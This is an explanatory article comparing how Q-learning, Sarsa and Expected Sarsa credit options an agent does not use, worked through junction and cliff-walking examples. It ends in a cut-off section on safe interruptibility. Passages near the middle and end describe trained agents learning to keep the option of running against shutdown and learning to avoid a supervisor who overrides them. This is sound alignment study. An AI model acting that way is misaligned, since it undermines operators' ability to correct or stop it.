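# How Q-learning, Sarsa and related learning rules value options an agent does not use

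## What does it mean for a learned value to credit an unused option?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, then receives a numerical reward and observes the new state. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Most methods for this learn a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given state onward.

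Any such estimate depends on what the agent will do later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Sarsa learns the value of the policy the agent is following, while Q-learning learns the optimal value whatever policy produced the experience. This difference can decide whether a state gains value from an available action that the agent never takes.

### Rewards, policies and values

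The quantity that a value function predicts is the return. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define it as the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ at 0 only the next reward counts, and with γ at 1 all rewards count equally. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* that at γ = 0.99 a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away and 0.84 to one 17 steps away, which slightly favors the shorter route. Many tasks break into episodes, such as single games or trips through a maze, and designers often omit the discount in these tasks. An episode ends in a terminal state, whose value is zero because no reward can follow it.

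A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state. One common policy is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent picks at random a small share of the time, epsilon, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With two actions and an epsilon of 0.1, the agent chooses the action with the higher estimate 95% of the time and the other 5%. In Murphy's figures, this split is the same whether the two estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9, so the agent tries an action it rates far below the best as often as one it rates nearly as high.

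The state value V of a state under a policy is the expected return when the agent starts there and follows that policy from then on. The action value Q belongs to a state and an action together. It is the expected return when the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterward. The state value is therefore an average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities π(a|s):

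V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

An action with probability zero contributes nothing to this sum, however good or bad it is. The optimal value of a state, by contrast, is the largest expected return that any policy can achieve from there. It equals the highest optimal action value in that state and does not depend on the agent's current policy.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the gap with a hole of golf. Each stroke earns a reward of −1, so the value of a position is minus the number of strokes still to come. For a player who only uses the putter, the tee is worth −6. Its optimal value is −3, for two drives and a putt. The course and the available clubs are the same in both cases, but only the optimal value includes the strokes saved by using the driver.

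A policy's value can also fall below the optimum because the agent sometimes takes harmful actions. In another of the textbook's examples, an agent moves around a grid of 25 cells, choosing each of four directions with equal probability. Two special cells give rewards of 10 and 5, and bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. The bottom left corner is worth −1.9 under this policy, largely because the agent keeps hitting the edge, and 14.4 under an optimal policy.

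### Credit for an option

An option here is an action or continuation available in a state, not the multi-step routine that reinforcement learning researchers also call an option. The credit for an option is the state's value with the option minus the state's value without it. For the golfer who only putts, the value of the tee is −6 with or without the driver in the bag, so the driver's credit is zero. Under optimal play, removing the driver lowers the tee's value from −3 to −6, so the driver's credit is 3 strokes.

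For a single state the two kinds of credit have simple formulas. Suppose that removing an option changes nothing about the other actions there, and that the agent, when the option is missing, spreads its probability over the remaining actions in their old proportions. Write p for the probability with which the agent takes the option, Q for the option's action value and V₀ for the state's value without it. With the option present, the state is worth pQ + (1 − p)V₀. Subtract V₀, and the credit under the policy is

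p (Q − V₀)

This credit is zero when the agent never takes the option, small when it rarely does, and negative when the option is worse than the alternatives. In the optimal value, the credit is Q − V₀ if that is positive and zero otherwise, with Q and V₀ now computed for optimal play. It cannot be negative, because an optimal agent does not take an option that is worse than the alternatives.

Both kinds of credit are legitimate, because the optimal value measures what the best possible behavior would earn from a state, while the policy's value measures what this agent will earn. Errors arise when someone mistakes one for the other. A learned value is only an estimate, so the credit it gives the option may match neither formula. An experimenter can measure that credit by training the same learner twice, once with the option and once without, or by comparing two states that differ only in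 the option.

### How value moves from one state to another

The plainest way to estimate a state's value is to let episodes run to their end and average the returns that followed the state. Sarsa, Q-learning and their relatives do not wait. Suppose the agent leaves state S, receives reward R and arrives in state S′. The simplest rule of this family then moves the estimate for S part of the way toward the reward plus the discounted estimate for S′:

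V(S) ← V(S) + α [R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. This kind of update is called a backup because it carries value back from a state to the one before it. Its target contains another estimate, so the method learns "a guess from a guess", which Sutton and Barto call bootstrapping.

In their example, a commuter leaving the office expects to be home in 30 minutes. Five minutes later, the commuter reaches the car, sees that it is raining, and expects the rest of the trip to take 35 minutes. The new target for the office estimate is 5 + 35 = 40 minutes. With a step size of one half, the estimate rises from 30 to 35 minutes before the car has moved.

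Bootstrapping can give a state value from outcomes that never followed it. Sutton and Barto give an example with eight episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B and ends, with no reward at either step. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. Averaging the returns gives A a value of 0, because the only visit to A led to no reward. Repeated backups over the same data give B a value of 3/4 and then give A the same value. If the future depends only on the current state, 3/4 is the better prediction for A, and Sutton and Barto expect it to have lower error on new data. But if the estimate for B is wrong, backups also pass that error to A.

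A learner that stores action values has one estimate for each action in the next state, and the designer must choose which of them goes into the target. This choice can determine whether an unused option gets credit.

### Options the learner never tried and options it no longer uses

A backup can use data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Sutton and Barto call the policy that chose the actions in the data the behavior policy, and the policy whose value the learner estimates the target policy. The two are the same when an agent evaluates the policy it is following, but they differ when a learner studies records of a human expert's actions, or when an agent explores at random while estimating the reward it would get if it stopped exploring.

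Estimating one policy from another's data requires coverage, meaning that every action the target policy might take must also appear in the data. In the textbook's version, any action with a positive probability under the target policy must also have a positive probability under the behavior policy. Even then, a rare action may be missing from a finite set of records. Coverage also depends on the target policy, so records of a golfer who only putts are enough to evaluate putting but useless for evaluating a policy that drives from the tee.

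An unused option may be one that appears nowhere in the learner's data, or one that has been tried but that the agent's present policy does not take. In the second case, the agent may have explored the option early on and then settled on something else, or a different policy may have produced the data. Either way, the learner has evidence of the option's reward, so a value that includes the option can be accurate about the reward the agent could get.

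For an untried option there is no such evidence. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent with a deterministic policy, one that always picks the same action in a given state, observes returns only for that action, so its estimates for the others never improve. If the learner keeps its values in a table, the entry for an untried action stays at its initial value, which can be misleading. If every entry starts at zero in the golf task, the untried driver appears to finish the hole without taking a stroke, which is better than the true value of any shot on the course. A backup that uses the highest estimate in the next state would then pass this arbitrary value to earlier states as if the agent had learned it from experience. A neural network has no separate entry for each action, so its estimate for an untried action depends on how it generalizes from the actions it has seen.

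In practice, most agents keep exploring a little, so they are near the boundary between using an option and not using it. An epsilon-greedy agent still occasionally tries options it doesn't prefer, so p in the credit formula is small but not zero for those options. A small p can still matter when the option is bad enough.

### Why the credit matters

Many training methods use a learned value function to judge states or actions while a policy is still changing. The value function is called the critic, and the policy it helps train is called the actor. Errors in the critic affect the actor's behavior. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on agents that learn first from recorded data and then from live experience, warns that training can steer a policy toward bad actions whose values the critic has misestimated.

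A critic that values unused options may push an agent to keep options it has no use for, including the option to keep running when its operators want to shut it down. This is a concern in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Their theorems cover optimal policies, not trained ones, so whether a trained agent also tends to keep options open depends partly on what its critic has learned to value.

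### A junction and a corridor

A small example is enough to separate the learning rules. A corridor, K, has one exit, x, which pays 1. A junction, J, has three:

| Exit | Pays | Available in |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | J and K |
| y | 2 | J only |
| z | −8 | J only |

Each exit ends the episode, and rewards are not discounted. In J the agent nearly always takes x, although y gives a higher reward. The example assumes this habit; a person may have written the policy, or it may not yet reflect the agent's experience. The agent occasionally leaves by y or z, so it has tried both.

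K is worth 1 under any policy because it offers no choice. J is the same as K but with two more exits, y and z, so the value of J minus the value of K is the joint credit for y and z. If an earlier room had one door to J and another to K, an agent that followed its value estimates would choose the door to J if this difference were positive and the door to K if it were negative. What should J be worth compared with K?

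## How do Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa value the same option?

Q-learning values the junction J at 2, because J's best exit is worth 2. Expected Sarsa weights the value of each exit by how often the agent takes it. If the agent leaves by x 98% of the time and by y and z 1% of the time each, Expected Sarsa values J at 0.92. Both rules value the corridor K at 1, so J's two extra exits add 1 to its value under Q-learning and subtract 0.08 under Expected Sarsa. The rules give each exit the same value but combine those values differently when they update the value of an earlier action.

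### Three rules and their targets

Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa all apply the same kind of backup to action values. After the agent takes action A in state S, receives reward R and arrives in state S′, the update is:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [target − Q(S, A)]

Only the target differs from rule to rule:

- Q-learning: R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a)
- Sarsa: R + γ Q(S′, A′)
- Expected Sarsa: R + γ Σₐ π(a|S′) Q(S′, a)

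Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the actions available in S′. Sarsa uses the estimate for A′, the action the agent takes next. Expected Sarsa averages the estimates in S′, weighted by the probabilities of a policy π. If S′ is terminal, no action follows, and all three targets are just R.

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). Existing methods for calculating an optimal policy required complete knowledge of the environment. In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls wondering whether an agent could learn an optimal policy while experiencing its environment one state at a time. Several algorithms seemed possible, and he describes Q-learning as "the simplest method of all".

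Sutton and Barto trace the history of Sarsa and Expected Sarsa in *Reinforcement Learning*. Rummery and Niranjan introduced Sarsa in 1994 as "Modified Connectionist Q-learning". Sutton renamed it in 1996 after the five items each update uses (S, A, R, S′ and A′). George John described Expected Sarsa in 1994 but called it Q-learning. Van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues did not know of John's work when they proved that the rule converges in *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* (2009). They also set out hypotheses about when it would outperform Sarsa and Q-learning.

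Expected Sarsa's target can use a policy π other than the one that chose the actions in the data. If π is greedy, it always takes the action with the highest estimate, so the weighted average equals that estimate and Expected Sarsa becomes Q-learning. Q-learning therefore estimates the value of the greedy policy, whether or not the agent follows it.

### One update for the door to J

Suppose an earlier room has a door to J, and going through it earns no reward. The agent has used all three exits many times. Each exit ends the episode, so its target is its payoff, and every rule estimates x at 1, y at 2 and z at −8. The door's current estimate is 1, the step size is 0.1 and there is no discounting.

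Under Q-learning, the target for the door is the highest of the three estimates, 2. The door's estimate rises from 1 to 1.1.

Under Expected Sarsa, the target is the average over the agent's policy:

0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.01 × (−8) = 0.92

The door's estimate falls from 1 to 0.992.

Sarsa cannot update the estimate until the agent has chosen an exit. If the agent chooses x, the target is 1 and the estimate stays at 1. If it chooses y, the estimate rises to 1.1, and if it chooses z, the estimate drops to 0.1. The average of these estimates, weighted by how often the agent chooses each exit, is 0.992, the same as under Expected Sarsa.

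After many updates, the door's estimate approaches 2 under Q-learning and 0.92 under Expected Sarsa. Under Sarsa it keeps fluctuating around 0.92, with a standard deviation of about 0.21 at this step size. That is more than twice the 0.08 by which J falls short of K, so at any given moment Sarsa may rank the two rooms in the wrong order. Expected Sarsa avoids this noise by averaging over the next action instead of sampling it. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that its updates have no variance in a deterministic environment, so a step size of 1 is possible. Here, one such update would set the door's estimate to exactly 0.92.

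If a second door leads to K, an agent that chooses by Q-learning's values goes to J, and one that chooses by Expected Sarsa's values goes to K. The better choice depends on what the agent will do in J. If it keeps its habit of leaving by x, it gets 0.08 less reward per episode on average by going to J than by going to K. If it can switch to y, it gets 1 less by going to K.

### Which exits earn the credit

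Q-learning's target uses only the value of the best option. Adding z alone to the corridor leaves its value at 1, because the agent can still take x. Adding y alone raises the value to 2, and a further exit with a reward of 1.9 or 2 then adds nothing. If two exits each have a reward of 2, removing either one leaves the value at 2, so neither gets any credit individually, although removing both would lower the value by 1. When the estimates are accurate, adding an option therefore raises the value only if it is better than the current best. When they are noisy, adding options can raise the value even if none is better, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

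Expected Sarsa gives every exit that the agent sometimes takes a share of the credit or blame. By the formula p(Q − V₀), the credit for y is about 0.01 and the credit for z is about −0.09. Write p_y and p_z for the probabilities with which the agent takes y and z, with x taking up the rest. The value of J is then

1 + p_y − 9p_z

J is worth more than K only if the agent takes y more than nine times as often as z. An agent that takes y 10% of the time and z 1% of the time values J at 1.01, even though it takes x on most visits.

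A penalty for bad options can change which route is best. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives an example with three states and two actions, left and right. In one state, going right is slightly better for an agent that never explores, with a value of 75.8 against 74.9 for left. If the agent explores half the time, it sometimes takes a bad action in another state, and left becomes better, at 58.8 against 58.6. The cliff-walking task, a standard test on a grid, produces the same kind of reversal.

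### When the agent has never tried y

So far the agent has tried every exit. Suppose instead that it has tried x and z but never y, so the table entry for y stays at its initial value. If the table starts at 0, the highest entry in J is the 1 for x, so Q-learning values J at 1 even though y gives a reward of 2. If the table starts at 5, Q-learning values J at 5, which is more than the reward from any exit.

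This error affects Expected Sarsa less. If its target policy never takes y, the entry for y has no weight, so its initial value does not matter. If the target policy takes y 1% of the time, an entry of 5 instead of the true 2 raises the value of J from 0.92 to 0.95. But Expected Sarsa does not eliminate the problem. Van Hasselt (2011) notes in *Insights in Reinforcement Learning* that learning from the value of a state the agent has not yet visited biases the estimate toward that state's arbitrary initial value.

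An agent that acts on its own estimates tends to correct the ones that are too high. If its entry for y is 5, the agent goes through y, receives 2, and the entry starts to fall. If the entry is 0, the agent has no reason to try y, so the error can last. Watkins illustrates this in *Turing Award 2025* with Q-learning on a grid of 500 by 500 cells, where every initial value was below the optimal one and the agent chose at random 10% of the time. Partway through learning, the agent had developed visibly suboptimal "path habits". Initial values above the optimum would have made it "pathologically exploratory", which Watkins considers acceptable on such a small grid but undesirable in larger environments.

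### When on-policy values reward open options

An on-policy value can also rise because an agent has more than one good way to go. Suppose a junction has two exits, and each pays either 0 or 2, with equal chance and independently of the other. The agent sees both payoffs when it arrives and takes the better exit. There are four equally likely cases:

| Left exit pays | Right exit pays | Agent receives |
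|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

The agent receives 1.5 on average. A corridor with only one of these exits is worth 1, so the credit for the second exit is 0.5.

Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa all give the door to the junction this credit of 1.5. The learner treats each combination of visible payoffs as a separate state, worth 0 or 2 to an agent that takes the better exit. Updates for the door average over these states as the agent encounters them. The agent uses only one exit on each visit, but it uses both over many visits.

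The second exit gets credit only if the agent can see the payoffs and respond to them. If it has to choose blindly, each exit is worth 1 on average, the higher of the two values is also 1, and the second exit adds nothing to the junction's value under any of the rules. If it can see the payoffs but always goes left out of habit, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa value the junction at 1, while Q-learning still values it at 1.5. An on-policy learner can therefore learn to keep options open without a maximum in its target, as long as the agent takes different options in different circumstances.

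### What the estimates converge to

The values given so far are the ones that the estimates approach after enough learning. Proofs that they get there share several conditions. The learner must store its estimates in a table and go on updating every entry without end. The step sizes must also shrink at a suitable rate:

Σα = ∞ and Σα² < ∞

The first condition keeps the updates large enough, in total, to overcome any poor early estimate. The second makes the updates eventually small enough for the estimates to settle. A step size of 1/n at an entry's nth update satisfies both conditions. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second, so the Sarsa estimate for the door to J never stopped fluctuating.

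Under these conditions, the learner's rule and the agent's behavior decide what the estimates approach:

| Rule | Agent's behavior | Estimates approach | Value of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Any that keeps trying every action | Optimal values | 2 |
| Sarsa | Fixed policy, taking x 98% of the time | Values of that policy | 0.92 |
| Sarsa | Epsilon-greedy, with epsilon fixed at 0.03 | Values of the best policy that explores this way | 1.89 |
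| Sarsa | Exploration fades but never stops | Optimal values | 2 |

Q-learning requires less of the agent's behavior to converge than Sarsa or Expected Sarsa do, and it can converge even when the agent always chooses at random. Watkins's thesis only sketched a proof of convergence. Peter Dayan pointed out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, and he and Watkins published a corrected proof in 1992.

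Sarsa estimates the value of actions under the agent's current behavior, so its estimates approach optimal values only if that behavior becomes optimal. Singh and colleagues proved that the estimates do approach optimal values if the agent tries every action infinitely often in every state it keeps visiting, and its choices become greedy in the limit. An epsilon-greedy agent can meet both requirements by setting epsilon to c/n on its nth visit to a state, where c is a number between 0 and 1. Epsilon then shrinks toward zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring. Exploration does become rare, though. With three exits and c = 0.9, random choices would send the agent through z only about twice in its first thousand visits to J.

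The proof shows exactly how Sarsa and Q-learning are related. Sarsa's target is equal to Q-learning's target plus the term

γ [Q(S′, A′) − maxₐ Q(S′, a)]

This term is zero when the agent takes the action with the highest estimate and negative when it takes an action with a lower one. For the agent that habitually leaves J by x, the term averages 0.92 − 2 = −1.08. Without the term, Sarsa would be Q-learning, whose expected updates reduce the largest error to at most the discount factor times its previous size. The proof assumes the discount factor is below 1. As exploration fades, actions with lower estimates become rare and the term's average goes to zero, so Sarsa ends up at the same values as Q-learning.

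If epsilon stays fixed, the extra term does not vanish. Singh and colleagues showed that Sarsa then finds the best policy among those that explore in the same way. In J, an epsilon of 0.03 gives the exit with the highest estimate a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. These are the probabilities from the original example, except that y now has the 0.98 instead of x, so J is worth 1.89. Q-learning values options as if the agent will not explore, so it does not in general find the best policy for an agent that must keep exploring. But Singh and colleagues call their result for Sarsa "somewhat self-contradictory", because the step sizes shrink until an agent that explores forever can no longer learn from what it discovers.

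Van Seijen and colleagues proved that Expected Sarsa converges under the same conditions as Sarsa. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees when the estimates are not stored in a table, for example when a neural network produces them.

### Why a greedy learner soon uses what it credits

In the original example, Q-learning credits y because its entry in J is 2, the highest of the three. A greedy agent also picks the exit with the highest entry, so it takes y on its next visit to J, and y is no longer unused. Expected Sarsa has the same 2 in its table, and its policy average also moves toward 2 once the agent favors y.

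Sarsa's target contains no maximum, but the agent can introduce one by choosing the action it values most. Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević (2024), in *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients*, observe that both Sarsa and Q-learning depend on maximizing over action values. Q-learning maximizes in its target, while Sarsa reaches optimal values only if the agent's choices become greedy in the limit. If the agent always chooses greedily, the two targets are identical. The algorithms can still differ slightly, because Sarsa picks the next action before the update and Q-learning picks it afterward. This matters when an action returns the agent to the same state, since the update may then change which action looks best.

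A purely greedy agent can also miss a good option under either rule. If all entries in J start at 0 and the agent happens to take x first, the entry for x rises above 0 and the agent never tries y. Both rules then value J at 1. Singh and colleagues note that greedy learning is therefore not guaranteed in general to find the optimum, though it had worked well in several applications, including a world-class backgammon program and an elevator controller.

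Q-learning continues to credit an option that the agent has tried but does not use only if something prevents the agent from choosing the actions with the highest estimates.

With epsilon fixed at 0.03, continued exploration makes Q-learning's value for J 0.11 higher than Sarsa's, compared with 1.08 higher when the agent habitually takes x. The gap grows as the reward for a bad choice gets worse. If z gave a reward of −800 instead of −8, the exploring agent would receive −6.03 on average in J, and Q-learning would still value J at 2. Although the agent now takes the good option on nearly every visit, Q-learning overstates what it will receive because it leaves out the occasional exploratory choices of worse options.

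Overridden choices can keep the gap wide. Suppose the agent has learned that y gives a reward of 2, and a person or a safety program then starts sending it out by x whenever it chooses y. If the learner records the exit the agent took, it gets no new data on y, and the entry for y stays at 2. Q-learning therefore continues to value J at 2, while the agent receives 1. That value is still correct for leaving by y, but it overstates what the agent will receive as long as the overrides continue.

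The gap can also persist when the learner studies data that another policy produced. If the records show someone leaving J by each exit a third of the time, Sarsa values J at (1 + 2 − 8)/3, or about −1.67. Expected Sarsa, with the 98% habit as its target policy, gives 0.92, and Q-learning gives 2. Each number is correct for a different policy. If the learner never gets to act, the value it assigns to y never leads to anyone taking y. If the person in the records never used y, the learner also cannot test its estimate of y.

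## What does the cliff-walking example show?

Cliff walking is the standard demonstration that Q-learning and Sarsa can produce different behavior. The agent takes the action it rates highest, apart from a small share of random steps, whereas the agent in J left by x out of habit. Those random steps are enough for the two rules to lead to different routes.

### The grid and its routes

The task is Example 6.6 in *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner, and its goal is the bottom right corner. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Each ordinary step earns −1. A step into the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The episode continues until the agent reaches the goal. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent is epsilon-greedy with an epsilon of 0.1.

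The shortest route takes 13 steps, going up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. A route one row higher takes 15, and one along the top row takes 17. An agent that never stepped at random would therefore do best on the edge.

Q-learning learns the route along the cliff edge. Sarsa learns a longer route, labeled the "safer path" by Sutton and Barto, through the upper part of the grid. Although its route is longer, the Sarsa agent earns more reward per episode during training.

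### What the random steps cost

With an epsilon of 0.1 and four actions, the agent takes its preferred action 92.5% of the time and each of the other three 2.5% of the time. In the ten cells along the edge, one of those three leads off the cliff. The chance of passing all ten without a fall is about

0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.78

so a crossing ends in a fall about 22% of the time. After each fall the agent has to start again, which makes an average of 0.22/0.78, or about 0.29, falls for every successful crossing. At 100 per fall, that is a loss of about 29 per episode, on top of the wasted steps.

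A single backup shows how the rules treat this loss. Consider the edge cell in the sixth column, which is 7 steps from the goal. Once Q-learning's estimates have settled, its table holds these values for the cell:

| Action | Estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right | −7 | 92.5% |
| Up | −9 | 2.5% |
| Left | −9 | 2.5% |
| Down, off the cliff | −113 | 2.5% |

The −113 consists of 100 for the fall and 13 for a new trip from the start. When the agent arrives in this cell from the one before it, Q-learning's target uses the highest entry, −7. Expected Sarsa, given the same table, would use the average:

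0.925 × (−7) + 0.025 × (−9 − 9 − 113) = −9.75

The difference is 2.75, and 2.65 of it comes from the possible fall. An on-policy rule subtracts a similar amount in every edge cell, and each backup passes the lower value to the preceding cell. Over ten cells, these deductions far outweigh the two steps that the edge path saves.

Solving for the expected return of each route gives the full comparison:

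| Route | Steps | Return without random steps | Average return with epsilon at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | −13 | about −50 |
| One row higher | 15 | −15 | about −21 |
| Top row | 17 | −17 | about −22 |

These averages include random steps in every direction. They also include falls that no route can rule out, because the cell to the right of the start is part of the cliff and even an agent heading for the top row sometimes steps into it on its first move. The average for the edge route varies by a few points, depending on how the agent continues after a random step pushes it off the route.

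By these figures, the best route for an agent that keeps exploring is the 15-step one, one row above the edge. A fall from there takes two bad steps in succession, which is rare enough that moving up to the top row isn't worth two more steps. But the two routes differ by only about 1 per episode, and Sarsa's estimates are noisy. If the agent moves right along the edge and then happens to step off, Sarsa's target for the move right is −1 − 113 = −114, although that move was harmless. Swings of this size can easily hide a difference of 1, which probably explains why the path in the textbook's figure runs along the top.

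### The learning curves

Sutton and Barto plot the reward per episode over 500 episodes of training. After an initial period, Q-learning has learned the values of the optimal policy, but its agent keeps falling off the cliff and earns less reward than Sarsa's.

This result depends on scoring the agents while they explore by taking random steps. If both stopped exploring after training and followed their preferred routes, Q-learning's agent would earn −13 and Sarsa's, on the top row, −17. Q-learning has therefore found the better route for an agent that doesn't explore.

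Van Seijen and colleagues ran a larger comparison that added Expected Sarsa and varied the step size from 0.1 to 1, again with an epsilon of 0.1. They measured the average return over the first 100 episodes in 50,000 runs and over 100,000 episodes in 10 runs. Expected Sarsa did better than both Q-learning and Sarsa at every step size.

Over the first 100 episodes, Expected Sarsa did best with a step size of 1, the largest possible, because its updates have no noise on this deterministic grid. Sarsa, which samples the next action, needed a smaller step size.

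Q-learning also did best with a step size below 1, which surprised the researchers because its updates have no noise on this grid either. They suggest that Q-learning first finds detours that stay away from the cliff, then shortens them until the agent walks along the edge. The agent falls more often as its route gets shorter, so if this explanation is right, Q-learning does worse during training partly because it finds better routes. A large step size helps the agent reach the goal quickly at first, but one slightly below 1 delays its arrival at the edge, so it earns a little more over the first 100 episodes.

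Over 100,000 episodes, the step size did not affect the average return of Q-learning or Expected Sarsa, because both had settled long before the end. Q-learning still had a lower return, so slow learning does not explain its disadvantage. Sarsa came close to Expected Sarsa only at a step size of 0.1. At large step sizes it did worse over 100,000 episodes than over the first 100, which van Seijen and colleagues attribute to diverging estimates that make the policy deteriorate after improving early on. Small step sizes therefore work for Sarsa in the long run but make it learn slowly at first, a trade-off that Expected Sarsa avoids.

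Walking along the cliff edge becomes riskier as the agent explores more. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, uses a variant in which reaching the goal earns 50 and a fall ends the episode. Raising epsilon lowered Q-learning's performance because the agent fell more often. At an epsilon of 0.3, the Q-learning agent still walked just above the cliff, while the Sarsa agent stayed farther away. On the textbook's grid, that epsilon would raise the chance of a fall during one crossing from 22% to 54%.

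Jensen also shows how much a cell's value depends on the policy. In one simulation the agent moved at random, and in another it followed the optimal policy. Both simulations started the agent in random cells to cover the whole grid. Under the random policy, cells near the cliff had low values even when they were close to the goal, because the agent often fell from there. Under the optimal policy, every cell had a high value, including those at the cliff's edge.

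### What happens as exploration fades

As exploration fades, Sarsa's values approach Q-learning's, so its agent should eventually prefer the edge too. The arithmetic shows where the preference changes. When epsilon is small, the chance of a fall during one crossing is about 10 × epsilon/4. A fall costs about 107 on average, counting both the penalty and the ground the agent has to cover again. The expected loss from walking along the edge is therefore about 267 times epsilon, and the cheapest detour costs 2 extra steps:

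| Epsilon | Expected loss from falls on the edge | Cost of the detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 2 | Detour |
| 0.0075 | 2.0 | 2 | About equal |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 2 | Edge |

When epsilon is below about 0.0075, accurate on-policy values rank the route along the edge highest, as Q-learning's values do. Both rules then lead to the same route, and the remaining difference between their values shrinks as epsilon falls.

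In practice, Sarsa's agent may take a long time to change its route. By the time epsilon is this small, the agent has learned to go up from the cell above the start, and it tries going right from there only about once in 500 visits. It formed its low estimate for the edge when it stepped at random more often, and it needs new experience there to correct that estimate. This is why the convergence results require exploration to fade slowly.

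Experiments with variants of Q-learning also suggest that its score on this task is lowered by random steps rather than poor route-finding. In *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, Waltz and Okhrin (2022) compared several variants that differ in how they estimate the highest value in the next state. Returns were higher when exploration decayed than when it stayed constant, and with decaying exploration the differences between the variants were close to zero.

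### Is Sarsa cautious?

Sarsa estimates the average return, which takes no account of risk as such, so its choice of the "safer path" does not show that it is risk-averse. Suppose one route always gives a return of −10, while another gives 0 half the time and −20 the other half. Sarsa's estimates for both approach −10, so they give no basis for preferring the predictable route, which a risk-averse learner would choose.

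At an epsilon of 0.005, walking along the edge saves two steps but carries a little over a 1% chance of falling. Sarsa with accurate values still chooses the edge, because the average return is higher there. Someone who wanted to avoid falls regardless of their effect on return would take the detour.

Sarsa does take the agent's own random steps into account. *Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise with a second environment, identical to the original except that with probability epsilon it replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one. The best any policy can do in this environment equals the best an agent with compulsory exploration can do in the original, because the randomness has only moved from the agent to the environment.

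On a cliff grid altered in this way, Q-learning would also learn to stay away from the edge. The random steps would be part of what happens after each action, so they would lower the estimate for moving right along the edge, and taking the maximum would not remove their effect. In the original task, Q-learning's estimate for that move leaves out the danger only because the danger comes from the agent's choice of action, and the target is calculated as if the agent will choose the best one.

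Off-policy rules can also learn to avoid the cliff. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) tested G-learning, an off-policy method, on a cliff task with a penalty of 5 for falling. G-learning's backup averages over the next actions early in training and moves toward the maximum as experience accumulates. It avoided the cliff even better than Expected Sarsa. The paper attributes this to the policy that G-learning evaluates early in training, which favors routes far from the cliff.

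### A route the agent cannot reliably follow

Q-learning's estimate for the start state is −13, which is correct for the optimal policy of following the cliff edge with no random steps. With epsilon at 0.1, the agent completes all 13 steps as planned only about 36% of the time (0.925¹³), and its average return is about −50, which is about 37 below the estimate.

The credit for the edge route differs in the same way. Without the edge, the best return for an agent that makes no random steps would be −15, so Q-learning gives the edge a credit of 2. An exploring agent averages about −50 along the edge and about −21 along the route one row higher, so Sarsa gives the edge a credit of about −29. This difference in sign changes which route the agent takes.

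Q-learning's agent tries to follow the edge route in every episode and takes the preferred action 92.5% of the time in each cell, so the route is not an unused option. Q-learning's estimate of the route is too high because it leaves out occasional bad actions, like the exits through z in the junction J, not because it includes a good action that the agent never takes, like the exit through y.

Cliff walking is therefore good evidence that a maximizing backup can base a state's value on later actions that the agent doesn't reliably take, and that this can reduce the agent's reward. It is weaker evidence about options the agent never uses, because nothing on this grid prevents the agent from taking the action it rates highest.

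## What happens when something overrides the agent's choices?

A supervisor can prevent an agent from taking the option on which its value estimates are based. In the earlier example, the supervisor sends the agent out of J by x whenever it chooses y. Q-learning still values J at 2, while Sarsa values it at 1. If there is also a third room whose only exit gives a reward of 1.5, then, apart from random steps, the Q-learning agent keeps going to J and receives 1. The Sarsa agent goes to the third room and receives 1.5, but it has also learned to avoid its supervisor.

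### Interruptions as changes to the policy

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for learning rules that do not teach an agent to avoid its supervisor. Their opening example is a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the robot gets no reward for the trip. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of its task, it has more reason to stay inside, although its designers set the rewards to favor the outdoor work.

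Their solution is to model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy and leave the environment as it was. An interruption scheme has three parts. An initiation function I(s) gives the probability that state s calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent a signal. An interruption policy chooses the actions while the interruption lasts, such as stopping or backing away from a ledge. A number θ (theta) between 0 and 1 limits how reliably the agent gives way. If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action a in state s becomes

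θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + [1 − θ I(s)] π(a|s)

Both θ and *I* belong to the agent. They describe how it responds once someone has pressed the button, not how often people press it.

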